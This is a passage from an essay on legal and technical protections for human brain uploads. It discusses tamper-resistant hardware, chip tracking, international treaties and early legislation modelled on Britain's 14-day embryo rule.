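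Some processors and AI chips already have tamper-resistant hardware that runs programs in a sealed area, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. On an H100, this slows typical language-model queries by less than 10%, although an upload spread over thousands of chips might lose more speed. The weakness is that the host has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted secret keys from the newest Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They could also use the keys to fake the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in protected mode. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* points out that many earlier designs have failed too. For now, such hardware might stop a dishonest employee, but not a skilled host who has time alone with the machine.

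Even perfect versions of these methods would leave gaps. Whoever scanned the brain would have had the images and the unencrypted file made from them, and encrypting the upload later would not protect any copies they kept. A host could also still pause or delete the upload, because encryption can't make the host pay for electricity. The upload could reduce that risk by leaving an encrypted backup elsewhere and dividing the key among five friends, any three of whom could together restart her.

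The same methods would help slaveholders. A data centre that could not read its customers' programs could not tell whether somebody was being tortured in one. Regulators could require hosts to run encrypted uploads only in approved software, with a line to the regulator that the host could not cut without stopping the upload. Criminals would not use the approved software, so this rule would protect the customers of lawful hosts but make little difference to hidden copies.

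### Hosts in permissive countries

A host who disliked the rules could send his uploads' files to a country that had none. Chomanski acknowledges that countries might define abuse more and more narrowly to attract research on uploads, and says he isn't sure how to prevent it. This is a serious problem for Chomanski's idea of letting uploads choose their citizenship, because an upload would need her host's permission to move to a country with stronger protections, and he could move her to one with weaker protections whenever he liked.

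Countries with strict rules could act on their own. Many already prosecute citizens who commit torture abroad, and could do the same to citizens who tortured uploads there. They could also refuse to buy what enslaved uploads produced. The United States bans imports made with forced labour, and since 2022 it has presumed that goods from China's Xinjiang region fall under the ban unless the importer proves otherwise. But digital work, such as a tax return sent by email, would be harder for customs officers to stop than a shipload of cotton, and a buyer might not be able to tell whether an upload or an AI system had done it. A ban would work best on large companies, which could demand records from their suppliers.

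A treaty could go further. Researchers have designed treaties of this kind to restrict dangerous AI development, and Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcing them into three tasks. For uploads, these would be:

- preventing registered data centres from running uploads secretly or abusing the ones they declared;
- tracking new chips so that they all went to registered data centres;
- finding chips that were already somewhere else.

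They expect the first two to remain possible as the hardware needed for a violation shrinks, but the third to become impossible. Tracking new chips is practical because so few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces nearly all the most advanced processors, three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips use, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A treaty among those companies' home countries could cover most new AI chips even if many other countries stayed out. It would miss home computers, which might be able to run a slow upload by the 2040s. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these out of their analysis.

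Inspectors could borrow methods from nuclear treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies the design of nuclear facilities and suggests similar checks to make sure data centres contain no hidden rooms. It also suggests searching the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips.

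A treaty on uploads would need some terms that an AI treaty could omit. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an upload and what counts as abuse, and agree to extradite people who broke the rules. They would also have to decide which country would take in rescued uploads and pay to store or run them. Without an agreement on this, police might be reluctant to raid a site where they expected to find 10,000 victims.

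### Whether to legislate before the first upload

Nobody knows what hardware an upload would need, how to recognise one from its power use or which biological details would make it able to suffer, which is a good reason to leave technical rules until later. A law that required inspections only above 10 megawatts would seem sensible today but might miss every upload in 2048. The American laws against AI personhood also show that legislators can determine an upload's legal status without considering uploads.

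Waiting until uploads exist to protect them would also be dangerous. The first upload would be at her host's mercy from the moment she woke, and even a fast legislature takes months to pass a law. George Dvorsky argues in Gizmodo that these problems need to be solved in advance. Chip tracking would also be much easier if it started early. If every new chip went to a registered site, inspectors would need to search only for chips made before tracking began, and most of those would wear out or become obsolete within a decade or two.

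Eckersley and Sandberg, like Hanson, think brain emulation would probably arrive less suddenly, and so more safely, if it came sooner. Early uploads would also be easier to find, since they would need larger machines. But hurrying the technology would leave less time to write the laws and would probably produce more damaged uploads, so this is a weak reason to rush.

Embryo research shows that early legislation can work. In 1990 Britain banned researchers from growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, at a time when nobody could keep them alive for nearly that long. In 2016 two teams, one of them British, grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Scientists have since argued for extending it, but they have had to do so in public before growing embryos for longer.

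A legislature could treat uploads in the same way by passing a short law now that makes it a crime to run a human emulation without a licence, gives any upload a guardian from the first day, and lets outsiders sue on the upload's behalf. The law would cost almost nothing while there were no uploads. Rules about chips, encryption and inspections could wait for a fixed trigger, such as the first convincing emulation of a mouse, which would give regulators a working example to test their methods on.
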